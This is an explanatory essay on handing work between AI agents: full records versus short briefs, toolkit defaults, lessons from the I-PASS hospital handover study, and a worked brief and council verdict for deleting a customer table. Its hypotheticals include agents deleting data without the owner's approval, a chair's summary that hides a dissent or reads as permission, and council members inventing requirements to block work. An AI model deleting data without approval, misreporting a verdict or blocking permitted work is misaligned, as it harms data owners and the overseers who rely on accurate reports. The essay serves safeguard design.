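A weak agent's record contains wrong guesses as well as evidence. Ganz and colleagues suggest that a strong model may anchor on these guesses and keep following a diagnosis it wouldn't have made itself. They didn't test this explanation directly. The record's length could also be a cause, since useful results are harder to find among many failed attempts. KC and Budathoki saw both problems when they read individual runs. Some successors trusted a mistaken interpretation, and some spent effort separating old dead ends from useful evidence.

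The presentation of the record may matter too. In the experiment with Claude and GPT, the strong model received the weak model's steps as part of its own conversation, with no sign that another model had taken them. Adding a notice that they came from another model raised Opus's success rate only from 69.3 to 70.5 per cent. But even with the notice, Opus wasn't told to check the earlier work, whereas the models in the other experiment were. That difference might explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. Another possible reason is that KC and Budathoki's models were closer in strength, and Devstral, which did worst with the files alone, gained most from Qwen's record.

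Strong agents may still need to see a weak agent's record in some tasks. In these repairs, the original task and the program's files contain nearly everything a capable agent needs, and it can find a missing detail by running the tests again. Deleting the customer table is different, because the command works without the owner's approval and no test fails. If only the record mentions that approval is missing, an agent that doesn't see the record won't know it needs approval before deleting the table.

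A weaker agent's record is more valuable in web research, because the facts that agent found may exist only in the record. When Sol read Luna's full record on 200 BrowseComp questions, the pair recovered 95.8 per cent of the quality gap. Sol needed about three fewer steps than it would have from scratch, though the whole process cost more than restarting. The researchers didn't test the same questions without the record, so the result doesn't show how much the record contributed.

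### What agent software passes on by default

Developers may never choose between these forms, because agent software comes with a default. OpenAI's toolkit normally passes on the full conversation, which can include the reviewer's search of the approvals file. A ready-made filter shortens that history by removing all tool calls, but the next agent then has to rely on what the reviewer wrote about the search.

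Defaults can also change. According to OpenAI's *Release process/changelog*, version 0.6.0 of the toolkit began packaging the earlier conversation into one message labelled as a recap, and version 0.7.0 made this optional again. Updating the toolkit could therefore change what the next agent read, even if the developer had not changed the application.

Anthropic's toolkit does the opposite by default. *Subagents in the SDK* explains that a new sub-agent doesn't receive its parent's conversation, tool results or main instructions. It gets its own instructions, the task text its parent writes and, normally, a project file of standing instructions called CLAUDE.md. The company could put the approval rule in that file so every sub-agent reads it, but the parent would still have to say in the task text that this approval is missing. In recent versions, Claude can also start a fork, a sub-agent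 that begins with a copy of the whole conversation, unless the developer blocks this.

Docker's *Handoff Tool* describes one tool that lets another agent take over the conversation with the user and a second that delegates a sub-task and collects the result. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* makes a similar distinction and recommends calling specialist agents as tools when the main agent should remain responsible for the answer.

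An agent given a short brief may still have broad powers. In a beta service for groups of agents, OpenAI gives each sub-agent its own context and a limited task, but all the agents have the same tools. If those tools include the delete command, a sub-agent could delete the customer table without having read the rule against it.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends agreeing on the contents of a handoff in advance. Its *AGENTOPS01-BP02 Design multi-agent handoff procedures with human-in-the-loop escalation* describes a structured package with the task, the completed work, items from memory and the reason for the handoff. The receiving agent should be able to reject a package that doesn't follow the agreed format. This is advice, not a default or a tested result, and none of the four fields is for binding conditions, so a package could follow the format and still omit the approval. AWS recommends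 a separate rule for passing high-stakes decisions to a person.

### What hospitals learned from structured handovers

*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer et al., 2014) tested whether a better handover procedure reduces harm in hospitals. The study covered 10,740 admissions to children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada, before and after doctors in training began to use a procedure called I-PASS. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness with plans for likely problems, and synthesis by the receiver. In the last step, the doctor taking over repeats the main points and can ask questions.

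Medical errors fell by 23 per cent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and spoken handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient. Preventable harm fell from 4.7 to 3.3 cases per 100 admissions. Other harm from treatment stayed about the same, at 3.0 and 2.8, which makes it less likely that the later patients were simply easier to treat. But the study had no comparison group of hospitals that kept the old procedure over the same period, and errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals.

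The programme also included training, feedback from observers and a campaign to change habits, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the fixed order of information. KC and Budathoki isolated the form of the brief much better and found hardly any advantage for fixed fields. Doctors can also question a colleague during the handover, whereas the agent that wrote a brief may no longer have the record in its context. But the synthesis step is easy to copy. Before an agent acts, the software could make it restate the binding conditions and compare its answer with the brief. This idea comes from hospitals, and the experiments above provide no evidence for it in agents.

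### A brief for the customer table

The brief below uses invented details and assumes the company has no backup. Experiments support some of its parts but didn't test this set of fields as a whole.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Free up storage. Deleting the old customer table is one possible way. |
| State | The table is intact and has no backup. A delete command is ready, but nobody has run it. |
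| Evidence and source | The access log for January to April contains one read of the table, on 31 March (record, entry 212). The approvals file contains no approval for this deletion (entry 240, checked on 4 May). |
| Failed attempts | The agent tried to identify the program behind the read, but several programs share the account it used (entry 218). |
| Open doubts | Which program read the table, and will it need the table again? |
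| Binding conditions | Do not delete the table until the data owner approves this deletion. Only the data owner can approve it. Until then, keep the table and write to the owner. |
| Permitted actions | Read the table and the logs, write to the data owner, and work on other tables within their own rules. |
| Full record | A link to the reviewer's record, with numbered entries. |

The wording of the binding condition has the best experimental support, because Sun and colleagues found that restoring its four parts stopped the forbidden actions. The evidence field keeps observations separate from conclusions. On its own, the conclusion "No program uses the table" would omit the read on 31 March and that the log covers only four months. With the source beside each claim, the next agent can check the relevant entry without reading the whole record.

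Failed attempts belong in the brief because they often leave no trace in the files. In the interrupted repairs, successors that received only the files needed the most events when they took over after a failed test. The median in those cases ranged from 63 events for Gemma to 191 for Devstral. This supports telling the next agent about the failure, though not necessarily in a separate field.

Liu's test with a ledger suggested that fixed fields can't make up for what the writer never worked out. Their practical advantage is that software can reject a brief with an empty field. But an agent can still write "none" after checking nothing, so each field should distinguish "checked and found none" from "not checked". Where possible, a program should fill in the field. For any deletion of customer data, it could copy the approval rule from the company's policy and look for a matching approval.

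The receiver also needs different instructions for facts and for conditions. It should treat factual claims as possibly wrong and check the important ones. It should obey a binding condition until the software has proof that the right person has approved the action, because if it questions the condition as it would a fact, it may find reasons to ignore it. This is design reasoning based on unequal harms, since an unnecessary stop only delays freeing some storage, while ignoring a necessary one can destroy the only copy of the data.

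dos Santos Filho (2026), in *ESAA-Conversational*, describes software that combines a short brief with a searchable record. It adds the visible conversations of several programming agents to a common log and creates a handoff file, a list of decisions and a list of tasks from it. A new agent reads these first and can then ask for messages about a topic or around a particular event. The software worked through 570 logged events during its own development, but there was no comparison with a summary or a full record. It also doesn't store raw results from tools, so it would contain the read on 31 March only if an agent had mentioned it in the conversation.

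### Bringing the brief into a council

When three members read the same brief, it affects them all. Let o be the chance that the brief omits the missing approval, and m the chance that a member overlooks it when the brief does mention it. If the members overlook it independently and can't look it up elsewhere, the chance that all n members miss it is

o + (1 − o) · mⁿ

Suppose o is 10 per cent and m is 20 per cent. A single reader misses the approval 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.2 = 28 per cent of the time. All three members of a council miss it 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.008 = 10.7 per cent of the time. With ten members, the figure is still just over 10 per cent, because extra readers can't restore a sentence that none of them received. The calculation favours the council, because it treats members' errors as independent when they usually overlap.

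One member could read the reviewer's record instead of the brief. If that member overlooks the approval 20 per cent of the time, whether or not the brief mentions it, the chance that all three miss it falls to

0.1 · 0.2 + 0.9 · 0.008 = 2.7 per cent

The numbers are invented, and the gain depends on the member telling the others what it found, but the calculation shows why different reading material can help more than another copy of the same brief. The council could also give one member the company's policy and ask it to list every rule that applies to the deletion before it reads anyone's opinion.

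A member with the record might pick up the earlier agent's mistakes as well as its evidence. One possible safeguard is to give that member the rules, commands and tool results first, and the earlier agent's reasoning only after the member has written its own answer. The experiment with Opus and Sol gives a reason to try this, but it tested only removing the whole record. OpenAI's ready-made filter instead removes tool calls and keeps the conversation.

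The question in the brief should also cover both the technical facts and the approval, as "May the agent delete the table now?" does. If the question is only whether any program still uses the table, the members can answer correctly without discussing permission. The agent that prepared the delete command shouldn't be the only one to word the question, because it may already think deletion is the right next step.

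### Getting the verdict back out

Suppose two members vote for deletion because they think the table is unused, while the third objects that the approval is missing. The chair could report, "Most members consider the table unused and safe to delete." This describes the majority accurately, but the first agent would never learn about the objection. The chair's report can also mislead when the council decides correctly. All three members may agree to wait for the owner, and the chair may write that they "support the deletion, subject to the usual approval". The next agent could take that as permission to start.

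The chair shouldn't have to decide whether a binding condition is important enough to mention. Software can carry the conditions through the council separately from the chair's text. Let C_in be the conditions in the original brief, C_new those that members add, and C_met those for which the software has proof. The verdict must then contain

C_out = (C_in ∪ C_new) \ C_met

The symbol ∪ combines two lists, and \ removes the second list's items from the first. If the brief requires the owner's approval before deletion and a member finds a company rule that also requires a backup, both conditions go into the verdict. If the agent then makes the backup and the software confirms it, only the approval is still required. A unanimous vote for deletion doesn't remove that condition, because the members' agreement isn't proof that the owner has approved.

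Members should have to name the rule or authority behind a new condition. Otherwise, one cautious member could block every action by inventing requirements. An objection without a rule or authority behind it can still matter, so the verdict should quote it as a dissent in the member's own words. For example, a dissent about the read on 31 March doesn't itself forbid the deletion, but it gives the first agent a question to ask the owner.

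The verdict for the customer table could read: "Keep the table for now and ask the data owner whether to delete it. Only the data owner can approve the deletion, and they have not done so. One member also notes that an unknown program read the table on 31 March." A link to the full discussion should follow, so that the first agent can check the reasons without reading every withdrawn argument.

The agent that acts may receive even a careful verdict only in another model's words. Anthropic notes that a parent agent receives its sub-agent's final report but may summarise it in its own response, and suggests an explicit instruction when the exact wording must be kept. The software therefore still needs its own check before the delete command. The request to the data owner should include the dissent, because the owner may know that the read on 31 March came from the quarterly report.
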